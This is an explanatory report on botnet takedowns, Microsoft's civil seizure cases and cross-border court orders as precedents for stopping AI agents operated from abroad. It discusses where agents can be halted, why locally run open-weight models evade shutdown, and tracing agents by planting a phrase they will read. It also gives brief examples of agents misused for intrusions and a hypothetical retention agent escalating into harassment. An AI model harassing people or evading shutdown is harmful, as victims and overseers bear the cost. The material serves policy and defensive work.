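# Botnet takedowns and bulletproof hosting as precedents for stopping AI agents operated from abroad

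## How botnets, hosting and AI agents are controlled, and who can cut them off

A botnet is a network of computers that an operator has infected with malicious software and controls without their owners' consent. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords, spread ransomware and flood websites with traffic. Many of these criminals live in countries that will not arrest them, so for more than fifteen years companies, courts and police elsewhere have targeted the equipment instead. A takedown is a coordinated action that cuts an operator off from domains, servers or infected machines.

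An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and computers with little human supervision. An operator is any person or organisation that runs a botnet, a server or an AI agent. An agent's operator, like a botnet's, may be beyond the reach of the victims' police. Agents rely on other people's companies and machines, much as botnets do, so botnet takedowns are an obvious precedent for stopping them. How far the precedent applies depends on the details of that reliance.

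### From a botnet's operator to an infected machine

Suppose an operator wants 100,000 infected home computers to flood a bank's website. Home routers block most incoming connections, so the malicious software on each computer connects outward at intervals to a command-and-control server, which sends infected machines their instructions. The software looks up a domain name to get the server's numerical address, then sends a request across several networks to a hosting company's data centre, where the server replies with the order. Outside companies run nearly every stage of this process, and most of them can interrupt it.

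A registrar sells domain names, and a registry keeps the master list of names for an ending such as .com. Either can suspend a botnet's domain name so that lookups fail, or redirect it to a sinkhole, a server run by defenders. Infected machines then connect to the sinkhole, and the operator loses contact with them. Registrars and registries for generic endings have a contractual duty to respond to such abuse. ICANN, which contracts with both, explains the rules in its *Advisory*. Since April 2024, a registrar with actionable evidence that a name serves a botnet must promptly act to stop or disrupt that use, and a registry must at least pass the evidence to the registrar. Registries for country endings such as .ru and .cn set their own policies, but this gap matters less because botnets use those two endings far less than .com. Spamhaus, which tracks criminal infrastructure, reported in its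 *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) that it had counted 9,285 botnet control domains under .com in the first half of 2026, against 923 under .cn and 630 under .ru.

Registrars and registries can suspend a whole domain name, but not a single page or subdomain. If criminals have broken into a car dealer's website, suspending the domain name also takes down the dealer's email and every other site under that name. ICANN advises registrars and registries to weigh this damage and, in such cases, to consider contacting the owner or the host instead.

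A suspension also leaves the server running and every machine infected. If the malware carries a second domain name, it tries that one. Some families use an algorithm to generate large numbers of names across several registries, any of which can serve as a meeting point. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network says this is one reason such botnets are hard to shut down. If researchers work out the algorithm, they can predict the names and a registry can block them in advance, as a speaker explained at a March meeting whose transcript ICANN (2026) published. Verisign, the company that runs .com, has described registering one botnet's remaining available names to sinkhole them. This cut off only the names under endings that Verisign operates.

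The hosting company can switch off the server. In June 2026 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (2026), reported on a botnet of at least 17 million infected devices that was controlled from 200 servers in the Netherlands. Police seized several of the servers for their investigation, and the hosting provider took the botnet offline. Switching off servers leaves the devices infected, and an operator who still controls the domain name can rent another server and point the name there. Bulletproof hosts are hosting companies that knowingly serve criminals and ignore or evade complaints and legal orders, so defenders have to try the networks that connect these hosts to the rest of the internet.

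Those networks can discard traffic to a given address, which engineers call null-routing. Lumen Technologies, an American network company, used it against Aisuru and Kimwolf, two related botnets that flooded websites and relayed traffic for paying customers. CyberScoop cited an estimate that Kimwolf alone had infected more than 2 million Android TV devices. Lumen null-routed more than 550 command servers from early October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators restored service within hours of the early blocks. Lumen spent four months blocking new servers as they appeared. A network company can discard only the traffic that reaches its own network, and the blocked server keeps running.

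The infected machine is at the end of the chain. Its owner can clean it if they know about the infection, and sometimes the authorities clean it instead. Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*, reported in November that US authorities had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized US domain names connected with it. Doing both removes existing infections and closes a route to new ones, but only on machines the authorities can find.

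The account above applies only to botnets with a central server. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize, because the infected machines pass instructions to one another. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, credits this design with protecting the Sality botnet from system-wide disruption for an exceptionally long time.

Companies along the chain can usually cut off a customer under their own terms of service. If they refuse or want legal protection, someone has to get a court order. An operator with a few hours' warning can move to new servers, so applicants ask for an ex parte order, which a court grants without notifying the target or hearing its side. This is often a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that lasts until a court can hear arguments for a longer injunction. If nobody knows the operator's name, the plaintiff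 sues a Doe defendant, an unidentified person under a placeholder name. Microsoft has relied on this combination for its botnet seizures. For a server in another country, police may need mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state asks another to gather evidence or seize property for it.

### From an agent's operator to its victim

Suppose an operator tells an AI agent to break into a company's email. A program sends the goal to an AI model, and the model's output names a next step, such as testing a password. The program carries out that step and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the agent succeeds or the operator gives up. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) concludes that, for legal purposes, model output does nothing by itself, because only the program can turn it into an action. The program is ordinary software, so someone who revokes its passwords,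 closes its accounts or cuts its connections can stop it acting through them, whatever text the model produces.

The model usually comes from a model provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own or rented computers and sells access to it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the default way to deploy a capable agent, for criminals as well as businesses, because providers offer the strongest models without the cost of running them. The paper cites a lone operator who used tools from two American providers, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to break into several Mexican government bodies. A provider can close the account, which stops its output to the program, but commands the program has already received may still run, and the operator can open another account or switch providers. The provider also sees only the calls that reach it,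 not the program, its tools or its dealings with the victim.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's further involvement. Many people pay a hosting service to run such models for them, and that service can cut off an agent by closing its operator's account, just as the original developer could. An agent is harder to stop when its operator runs the model on their own hardware, because there is no provider to ask. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutting down an AI system inside data centres as relatively straightforward, but leaves open whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

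The program also runs on a computer, often a server rented from a different company than the one that runs the model. The server company can shut the server down, but the model stays available to its other customers, and the operator can restart the program elsewhere from a copy. Perez adds two places below the software where an agent could be stopped, the processors and the power supply. Cutting the power stops only the equipment on that supply and may corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened.

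Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give the program access to email, code storage, a bank or a victim's own systems. Whoever issued a credential can revoke it, often within minutes and without knowing who the operator is. Revoking a credential probably takes the least effort of any way to interrupt the program, but it is also the narrowest, since it ends only the access that credential gave. The program may retry, pick another tool or reach the same goal by another route.

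Finally, an AI agent depends on money to pay for its model and server. A bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange can freeze the source of that money, but the agent keeps running until the next bill is due, and an agent on prepaid or stolen accounts may not be affected. Payment companies may be more useful for keeping operators out than for stopping agents already running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, so that a rogue AI system cannot gather resources there.

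### Five locations

An AI agent operated from abroad has at least five locations that may differ: those of its operator, model, host, accounts and victims. A botnet has all of these except the model. The operator's location determines whether anyone will make an arrest. The locations of the model provider, the host and the companies that hold the accounts determine which governments can order each of them to act, and a company's head office may be in a different country from its servers. The victims' location matters mostly because it gives a court or police force a reason to take the case.

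Chocron and colleagues mention an espionage campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. Chinese police were unlikely to arrest anyone for it, but the company that supplied the model was subject to American law. Botnets, too, are often run from one country using servers in another. Of the 14,952 command servers that Spamhaus identified between January and June 2026, 4,244 were in the United States and 471 in Russia, though Spamhaus warns that these figures show where the servers are, not where their operators live. A hosting company's registered address can also be misleading. Stark Industries Solutions, which Spamhaus lists as a bulletproof host with 931 newly observed command servers in those months, is nominally registered in the United Kingdom, but analysts widely believe that it works for, and under, Russian-affiliated criminals.

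An agent operated from abroad can be easy or nearly impossible to stop, depending on where the systems it relies on are located. If only the operator is abroad, the victims' courts can reach everything the agent runs on. If the operator runs an open-weight model on a home machine and uses only accounts in their own country, the victims' country can do little by itself beyond blocking traffic and protecting the targets.

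### Rented machines and lawful users

Botnets run on hijacked computers, while most agents run on rented ones. Hijacking makes a takedown easier to justify, because the owner of an infected computer never wanted the operator's software. Redirecting its botnet traffic to a sinkhole takes nothing from anyone with a right to use the computer. Clean-up is slow, however, because there can be millions of owners to find. A rented computer belongs to a company that has a contract with the agent's operator and a payment record, and can end the rental without entering a stranger's machine. But the operator can easily replace a rented server, and may have rights to it that a botnet operator does not have to someone else's laptop. A criminal could also run an agent on hijacked computers, and investigators would again have to find the owners and clean up their machines.

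An agent may also have lawful users, and cutting it off may interrupt their tasks. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-retention agent that discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates into harassment. Its operator is an ordinary business, and other customers may be relying on the same agent for a refund or a booking. A sudden stop could leave a payment sent with no matching order. It also would not undo what the agent had already done. Perez lists messages, payments, orders and altered records among the effects that survive a halt at any point in the chain. Nobody depends on a botnet for honest work, though a careless domain suspension can still hurt bystanders.

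Stopping one agent without stopping others requires a way to tell them apart. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define an agent instance as a model and its supporting software set up for a particular user, with its own history and tools. They propose "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents, with three functions. The first, attribution, connects an action to an agent instance and, where necessary, to a person or company, for example through agent IDs. The second, interaction, shapes how agents deal with others. For example, a service might give agents a separate channel, which it could close during an incident while still serving human customers. The third, response, covers detecting and repairing harm through incident reports and rollbacks that void or reverse an agent's actions where possible. Chan and colleagues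 accept that no intermediary can monitor agents that people run locally, and hope that reports from those who deal with such agents will partly make up for this.

When an agent's foreign operator is unknown, the agent must be traced to an account early, because a provider cannot close an account it cannot identify. Neither the victim, who sees the attack, nor the provider, who sees the account, can easily match the two. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asking the provider to search a narrow window of its logs for the phrase. This requires the provider's cooperation and does not work for models that operators run themselves. Formal agent identities would help more, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes work by South and colleagues that adds agent credentials to the protocols people already use to sign in to websites. However,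 *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which designs an identity system for China, notes that there is no agreement on mutual recognition yet, so a European service would not automatically accept a Chinese agent's identity.

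## Microsoft's court-ordered seizures, from Waledac to Fox Tempest

In February 2010, Microsoft first combined a Doe lawsuit with a secret court order against a botnet, Waledac, which sent spam from infected PCs around the world. Microsoft did not know who ran it, so it sued 27 Doe defendants in a federal court in Alexandria, Virginia. Judge Leonie Brinkema issued a temporary restraining order requiring Verisign, the .com registry, to deactivate 277 domain names. Fox News' *Microsoft to Deactivate Botnet Army* reported that the lawsuit and the order were sealed so that Microsoft could cut the botnet's communications before its operators could re-establish them. According to the ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*, nobody was known to have tried this against malicious software before.

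The secrecy needed a justification because defendants normally have a right to hear about a case before a judge rules on it. Slides in ICANN's *DNS Abuse* call the ex parte order "a very extraordinary remedy" and justify it partly by the risk that a warned operator would destroy evidence. They also say the case was brought in Virginia because Verisign maintained the .com names there, and a Virginia judge could therefore give it orders wherever the operators lived.

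The order and the technical work around it cut off between 70,000 and 90,000 computers from the botnet. Waledac's machines could also pass instructions to one another, so security researchers disrupted that traffic while Verisign dealt with the domain names. Seven months later, Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reported that communications within the botnet were still disabled and that the company had seen no new infections. But owners were slow to clean up machines that were already infected. eWeek's *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet* gives 64,000 infected addresses in late July 2010 and 58,000 at the end of August. No defendant came to court, and Microsoft received what Acohido (2010), in *Microsoft gets legal might to take down spam botnets*, described as permanent ownership of 276 of the domain names.

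### From investigation to default judgment

Microsoft has filed around 40 cases since 2008, according to its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI*, and its cases against malicious software still follow the Waledac pattern. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) describes this pattern from the inside; Hogan-Burney was a manager at Microsoft and Ramsey is a lawyer who specialises in cybercrime cases. Investigators first map the domain names and numerical addresses that the operator uses. This takes time, and a partial map is of little use because infected machines can reconnect through any that Microsoft missed. Before filing, Microsoft checks with governments and other firms that it will not disrupt their work, and asks outside researchers to confirm that the listed addresses are malicious.

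The court stage is fast. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) lists the filings in a Florida case over two pieces of malware. On 10 June 2026 Microsoft filed a sealed complaint against five Doe defendants and motions to keep the case secret, notify the defendants electronically and demand evidence early. The next day the court granted the motions and issued a temporary restraining order. Microsoft asked to unseal the case on 23 June and published its notice to the defendants on 24 June. The court issued a preliminary injunction on 7 July, 27 days after the complaint.

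Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs both orders. To get a restraining order without notice, a plaintiff must give specific facts under oath showing that immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can be heard. Its lawyer must also state in writing any efforts made to give notice and why the court should not require it. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension.

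Apart from notice, the test is essentially the one for a preliminary injunction, as the judge in *Microsoft Corporation v. Premier Selling Technologies et al* noted. *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021) lists the four factors that courts weigh: the plaintiff's chance of winning, the irreparable harm it faces without an order, how that harm compares with the harm an order would do to the other side, and the public interest. Irreparable harm is fairly easy to argue in a botnet case, because an award of damages against an unknown person abroad is worth very little. The plaintiff also posts a bond to compensate anyone the court wrongly restrains. In Microsoft's botnet cases, the bond has been between $50,000 and $250,000.

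Once the seizure is under way, Microsoft has to notify people whose names and addresses it may not know. Courts let it do so by email and by publication on a website. For example, Microsoft identified three men behind Storm-1152, its name for a business in Vietnam that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts to criminals. In its *Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York accepted emails to addresses the men had given their internet providers, together with a public web page, as adequate notice. The seized domains would also display a link to the court's order for at least six months.

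Defendants then have 21 days to answer the complaint. Microsoft uses this time, and often many more months, to demand that internet companies hand over records that might identify the defendants. If the defendants never appear, the court clerk records a default and the judge can enter a final ruling against them, called a default judgment. In the Storm-1152 case, the clerk recorded the default on 13 August 2024, and Judge Paul Engelmayer signed the judgment and a permanent injunction on 29 August.

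### Orders to companies that nobody accuses

A court order against a botnet works through its instructions to registries and hosts, which have done nothing wrong. Ordering an anonymous foreigner to stop running the botnet achieves nothing by itself. An ordinary injunction does not cover such a registry, because it binds only the defendants, their agents and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them.

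For these companies, judges rely on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders necessary or appropriate to carry out their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a court could use the Act to require a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled on two lines, though nobody accused the company of a crime. The Court reasoned that the company was close enough to the matter, the FBI needed its help, and the burden on it was small. Transferring a domain name to a new owner fits these criteria well.

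In the Storm-1152 judgment, Engelmayer used the Act to order Verisign and the .me registry to keep five domain names registered to Microsoft through a registrar of its choice. He ordered two hosting companies and Cloudflare, which had relayed traffic to several of the sites, to keep the defendants' servers inaccessible. He also barred all five companies from letting the defendants rent another IP address to get around the order. He addressed this part of his findings to companies "with a presence in the United States". This is the main limit on the method, because a host with no American office or assets can ignore a New York judge unless its own country's courts or police step in.

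Most providers do not object to court orders, and Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say that American providers have insisted on them for decades. If a registry transferred domain names at Microsoft's request alone, the previous holder could sue, and a court order protects the registry from that risk.

### The claims, and why Microsoft can bring them

Microsoft cannot prosecute anyone, but it can sue. To have standing, it must show that the defendants injured Microsoft itself and that a court order would help. Its complaints therefore focus on harm to Microsoft's systems, brand and customer relations, even when other people suffer the worst losses. Microsoft's *Complaint* against Storm-1152, for example, opens with the bots that got past Microsoft's security checks by posing as human customers.

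The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal law against breaking into computers. It also lets anyone sue over a violation that causes them damage or loss, though the losses must usually reach $5,000 in a year. That threshold is low for a company that employs a large team to investigate intrusions.

Trademark claims under the Lanham Act are straightforward when criminals build a fake Microsoft website, but less so when malicious software merely runs on Windows. In the 2020 case against the Necurs botnet, *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, the court accepted that the malware altered Windows so much that Windows became a counterfeit product. The operating system no longer worked normally but still carried Microsoft's marks, and its users did not know that someone else was controlling it. The theory is ingenious but a bit of a stretch, and no defendant was in court to argue against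 it.

Trespass to chattels, the oldest of these claims, is probably the most natural fit for a botnet. It is a common-law claim for interfering with another person's movable property, which used to mean things like carts and livestock and here means servers and the software on them.

Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) in 1970 with the Mafia in mind. It lets a business sue the people who take part in an "enterprise" that has injured it through a pattern of listed crimes, such as wire fraud. This is useful against criminals who specialise. For example, the malware Amadey gets attackers into a computer, and StealC steals the passwords on it. The two programs were written by different people, but Microsoft's investigators, helped by AI tools, found that both relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft therefore alleged a single conspiracy, and its investigators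 disrupted more than 200 command-and-control servers in one operation.

Other companies can do the same. In 2025, Google relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and RICO against BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, according to the *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. But a plaintiff needs an injury of its own, which a hospital would have if an attacker had encrypted its files. A charity could not sue simply because it thinks a botnet is dangerous.

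### Fox Tempest: when closing accounts was not enough

In May 2026 Microsoft used the procedure against a group it calls Fox Tempest, which was attacking through Microsoft's own cloud. Windows is more likely to trust a program with a valid code-signing certificate, a digital credential that verifies the program's source. Microsoft sells a service, Artifact Signing, that issues certificates lasting only 72 hours. From May 2025 Fox Tempest obtained these certificates under false names and used them to sign other criminals' malware.

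internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* summarises the court's opinion. Two of the four Doe defendants allegedly created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts, using shell companies and forged government identity documents to pass Microsoft's checks. They sold the resulting certificates to the other two and to other criminals. Prices ran from $5,000 to $9,500, with faster service for those who paid more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool*. One customer, a ransomware group, put signatures on fake installers for Microsoft Teams and bought search advertisements to lead people to them. Some of the people who ran the installer later found their files encrypted.

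Microsoft's investigators posed as customers to learn how the business worked. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) gives some of the technical evidence. Configuration files in a code repository led directly to the group's website, signspace.cloud. All the signing used an email address supplied by the group and came from very few IP addresses. Analysts also traced cryptocurrency payments to people who had spread several well-known kinds of ransomware.

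Microsoft could revoke the certificates without anyone's permission, and it revoked more than 200 in October 2025 and over 1,000 in all. The court noted that the October revocations had not stopped the defendants, and treated this as a reason to step in. The revocations failed because each certificate would have expired within three days anyway, and the group could get more as long as its false identities passed the checks. In February 2026 the group also changed its delivery method, giving customers access to ready-made virtual machines (rented computers simulated in software) at a hosting company called Cloudzy.

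On 5 May Microsoft sued in the Southern District of New York, and three days later it obtained a restraining order. Microsoft alleged racketeering, computer fraud and trademark violations. Under state law, it also accused the defendants of trespass to chattels, unjust enrichment and breaking their contracts with Microsoft. It could make the contract claim because the defendants had signed up as customers. Microsoft unsealed the case on 19 May. On 22 May the court granted the preliminary injunction in full, finding that Microsoft was likely to win and that, without the injunction, the scheme would do irreparable harm to Microsoft's reputation, its customers and the public.

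The court directed the registrar GoDaddy and Cloudzy to keep the domain name out of the defendants' hands. Microsoft pointed the group's domains at a sinkhole, and Cloudzy helped it disable hundreds of virtual machines. The court wanted the machines preserved because wiping them would have destroyed any information they held about the group and its customers. Microsoft closed about 1,000 accounts on its own authority. Cloudzy's location is unclear. Microsoft calls it American, Infosecurity Magazine places it in Dubai, and the opinion describes an offshore host. Because Cloudzy cooperated, the court did not have to find out whether it could force the company to help.

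The early results were good, though Microsoft is the only source for them. Microsoft saw far fewer of the group's certificates, and the group's sales agent complained to an undercover investigator and refused to sell any more. But the company's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group was already trying to move its customers to another company's signing service.

Fox Tempest is a closer precedent for AI agents than Waledac. Its operators got their certificates by opening accounts under false names, much as someone might buy access to an AI model. Microsoft was in the position of a model provider whose banned customers keep coming back. The lawsuit gave Microsoft power over the companies that supplied the operators with everything else, and a way to demand records that might identify the people involved, but no new power over its own accounts.

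### Lumma, and what to do about the next domain

The main developer of Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program, was in Russia and called himself Shamel. He sold the program to other criminals by subscription and told an interviewer in 2023 that he had about 400 active clients. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports more than 394,000 infected Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025.

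Microsoft sued in the Northern District of Georgia on 13 May 2025 and obtained an order that led to the seizure, suspension or blocking of about 2,300 domain names used by Lumma. At the same time, the US Justice Department seized Lumma's central command structure and disrupted the markets where criminals bought the program. Europol and Japan's cybercrime centre had infrastructure in their own regions suspended. More than 1,300 domains were redirected to Microsoft's sinkholes, so its staff could see which computers were still trying to connect. Microsoft could not have done all of this alone with a court order, and Lumma eventually came back despite the combined effort.

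A court order that lists 2,300 domain names does not automatically cover new ones. The slow solution is to go back to the judge. In the Storm-1152 case, Microsoft's law firm, Cahill, obtained a supplementary injunction in July 2024 because the defendants had kept operating in violation of the first one (Cahill, 2024). That took more work from lawyers and a judge, while an operator can register a new domain in minutes.

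In cases against hackers who work for governments, Microsoft asks the court to appoint a monitor. The judge decides once that the group is breaking the law and issues a standing order against it. When the group registers a new domain name, Microsoft takes its evidence to the monitor, who can approve the seizure under the existing order. In August 2018 one such monitor, called a special master, approved the seizure of six domains connected to Strontium, a Russian state-affiliated group. Some of the domains imitated US Senate services. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft Shuts Down 6 Russian Fake Websites* (2018) reported that the special master found "good cause" to believe that the group was "likely to continue".

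These arrangements can last for years. The Strontium case began in 2016, and Microsoft had taken over more than 100 domains by April 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft takes over domains controlled by Russia-based cybercriminal group Strontium*. The monitor stayed until March 2025, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. Microsoft now treats monitors as standard in cases against state groups from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The monitor is a real but narrow check, because someone outside the company looks at each new request. The 2020 order against the TrickBot botnet had less of a check. Lubin and Marinotti point out that it let Microsoft send data centres additional IP addresses on its own initiative as the operators moved.

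Microsoft's Statutory Automated Disruption program works without a judge, relying on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American copyright law, and similar laws elsewhere. Under that act, a hosting company is generally not liable for infringing material customers store on its servers if it removes the material promptly once the copyright owner complains. Hosts therefore tend to comply quickly, so if a criminal's server holds a copy of protected software, the copyright owner can send a notice and expect the host to act without a lawsuit. The customer can object, but has to give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of an American court, which few criminals will want to do.

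The program is useful for the long clean-up after a seizure. Microsoft has used it against new servers running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool popular with ransomware groups, and has also added Lumma to the program. But because the program relies on copyright complaints, it works only where the server holds copyrighted material, and hosts that ignore other complaints will probably ignore these too. If an AI agent ran on lawfully obtained software, there might be no grounds for a copyright complaint, however much damage the agent did.

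### No-IP and the researchers' sinkholes

Microsoft made its worst mistake in June 2014, when it obtained an ex parte order and took control of 23 domains from No-IP, a company in Nevada. No-IP gave its customers subdomains that kept pointing to their computers even when the computers' numerical addresses changed. People used them to reach home cameras and small servers, and criminals used them to control two kinds of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. Microsoft's lawyer Richard Boscovich said No-IP had not done enough about repeated reports of abuse, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Takes Action Against Alleged Malware Creators, Distributors*.

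Microsoft meant to sinkhole the malicious subdomains and leave the rest working, but lawful ones stopped working too. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Lubin and Marinotti quote, the effort to stop a botnet of 18,000 machines disrupted nearly 5 million innocent subdomains.

Hogan-Burney and Ramsey call it a brief outage and blame the technical execution rather than the legal procedure. They say that the same remedy had worked in an earlier case, and that Microsoft could not contact No-IP in advance because the company had seemed complicit. No-IP disputed that account at the time. It said in TechRadar's *Microsoft seizes 22 No-IP domains in malware crackdown* that Microsoft had never asked it to block any subdomains, even though No-IP had an open line to Microsoft's executives.

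The technical defence is only half convincing because, although the filter did fail, the ex parte procedure had also kept out No-IP, the one company that could have told the judge how many lawful customers were at risk. Microsoft and No-IP later settled. Krone, then a law student at New York University, noted that it was unclear whether the settlement covered losses to No-IP or its customers, and argued that Congress should specify what bystanders can claim. Anyone who asks a court to shut down a service that hosts both harmful and lawful AI agents should expect the same question about what bystanders can claim.

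In June 2013, Microsoft seized domains that controlled about 1,400 botnets, all built with Citadel, software for stealing bank passwords. Some of the domains already belonged to researchers, who were running them as sinkholes to study the infections and warn victims, and the seizure cut them off. CircleID's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Botnet Takedowns* (2014) accepts that the researchers, and perhaps police, had reason to be upset, but finds no harm to the general public, because nobody used the domains for anything except the botnets.

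Investigators had made a similar complaint the year before, about a seizure aimed at the Zeus malware. The Dutch security company Fox-IT said that Microsoft had hampered and even compromised large investigations in the United States, Europe and Asia, and predicted that others would stop sharing information with it (Krebs on Security, 2012). Microsoft's answer is the checks it now makes before filing. They are a sensible fix, and later operations such as Lumma suggest that police are willing to work with the company. Outsiders have little way of judging how thorough the checks are, because Microsoft makes them before a secret filing.

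### Hearings with one side and a private plaintiff

Lubin and Marinotti's more basic objection is that nobody in the courtroom argues against Microsoft. A restraining order is supposed to keep things as they are until a trial, but in a botnet case it takes down the botnet on the first day and no trial follows. They doubt that judges can assess long lists of technical addresses without an opponent to challenge them, and they see the small bonds as a sign that judges do not grasp what could go wrong.

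Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that judges regularly handle difficult subjects, such as patents on cancer drugs. Microsoft supports its requests with sworn evidence, and witnesses answer questions at hearings. Defendants get repeated notices, in their own language where Microsoft knows it, and can appear at any time. A default judgment is a final judgment, and American courts issue them every day. On the bonds, Hogan-Burney and Ramsey argue that the amount should reflect the cost to whoever the court restrains, and that shutting down servers used only for crime costs lawful users nothing.

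Microsoft has the stronger argument on finality, because a criminal who ignores emails about a lawsuit should not be able to block it. But the reply about bonds assumes that the list is accurate, which an opponent would test. The people most likely to find a mistake are those listed by accident, and they may struggle to take part in the case. After the Waledac order, TheDomains' *Microsoft Gets Hundreds of Domains Shut Down by a Federal Court* (2010) complained that holders of the listed names had to appear in Virginia by 8 March, and that anyone who could not afford the trip would lose.

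Mass trademark suits against foreign online sellers, known as the "SAD scheme," use the same kind of ex parte order and show how such orders can go wrong. *New York Judge Shuts Down a SAD Scheme TRO Request*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a suit in which the court granted a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and concluded that it had no jurisdiction only after those orders had done their damage.

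Lubin and Marinotti suggest letting the hosting companies take part in the hearing, or appointing an independent expert to advise the judge. Either seems worth the small delay, at least when the target is a service with lawful customers. The expert is safer if there is any doubt about the host, because a corrupt host would warn its client.

They also object to a private company choosing which botnets to attack, and call the practice "privateering", after the private ships that governments once licensed to raid their enemies. Such choices can affect foreign relations, and success in court may reduce the pressure on Congress to write proper rules. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey answer that Microsoft is simply a victim using the courts, as it would against a dishonest competitor. They say that it coordinates with governments in some operations but does not take direction from them, and that its customers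 should not have to wait years for an ideal international system.

Governments have used the same legal tool. In April 2017 the Justice Department filed a sealed request for an ex parte order against a Russian, Peter Levashov (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion*, 2017). But Lubin and Marinotti noted in 2021 that federal prosecutors could seek such injunctions only against botnets engaged in fraud or illegal wiretapping. Microsoft could bring many more kinds of claims, so in some cases it had more power than the state.

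As a result, takedowns happen where a rich company has been hurt. *Civil Takedowns*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the plaintiff pays for the investigation and the lawyers while everyone benefits, so few companies sue. It proposes standard forms of evidence, a lower standard of proof for quick and reversible measures, and eventually a specialised federal court. These reforms would make it cheaper for smaller companies to sue and put the requests before judges who see them regularly, but companies would still decide whether to sue.

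## Getting an order to work in another country: RedVDS and the Autistici/Inventati server

Microsoft's American court orders work because many registries and hosting companies have offices or assets in the United States. A judge in Virginia can fine a Virginia company that disobeys, but cannot send marshals into a data centre in Manchester. International law forbids a state to use its enforcement powers on another state's territory without permission, a rule the Permanent Court of International Justice laid down in the 1927 *Lotus* case.

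An English court will not usually enforce the American order as it stands, either. English judges have traditionally enforced a foreign judgment only if it is final and awards a fixed sum of money, and a temporary restraining order does neither. The Hague Judgments Convention, which took effect in the United Kingdom in 2025, covers more kinds of judgment, but it excludes interim measures such as restraining orders, and the United States has signed it without ratifying it.

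There are three main ways round this. A court can order a domestic company to change something it controls abroad, the plaintiff can sue again in the second country, or the first country can ask the second for help.

### Orders to a company at home

A judge can order a company under the court's jurisdiction to change something abroad if the company can do it remotely, and can punish the company at home if it refuses. Orders to domain registries already work this way. When the Virginia court ordered Verisign to deactivate Waledac's .com names in 2010, the names stopped working in every country, and no foreign court took part.

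American law treats data in much the same way. In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft challenged the warrant up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

Getting an order to work in another country is harder when the countries disagree about whether a company should do what the order requires. Two cases about Google's search results had different outcomes.

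Equustek, a small manufacturer of networking equipment in British Columbia, accused a distributor called Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved its material to new pages, and most of its customers were outside Canada. In 2014 a judge ordered Google, which nobody accused of wrongdoing, to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

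The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that order by seven votes to two in June 2017. The majority reasoned that most of Datalink's customers could still find it if the order applied only in Canada. It added that Google could ask for a change if the order forced it to break another country's law. Google then went to a federal court in California, which ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States because American law protects search engines from liability for other people's content. The British Columbia court kept its order in place in 2018 because the American ruling did not forbid Google to remove the sites.

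*Google v. CNIL* concerned the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain results removed from searches for their name. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, ordered Google to remove such results from every version of its search engine and fined it €100,000 when it refused. In September 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law required only removal from the versions for EU countries and measures to discourage Europeans from using the other versions. The court noted that many countries have no such right, or balance privacy against access to information differently.

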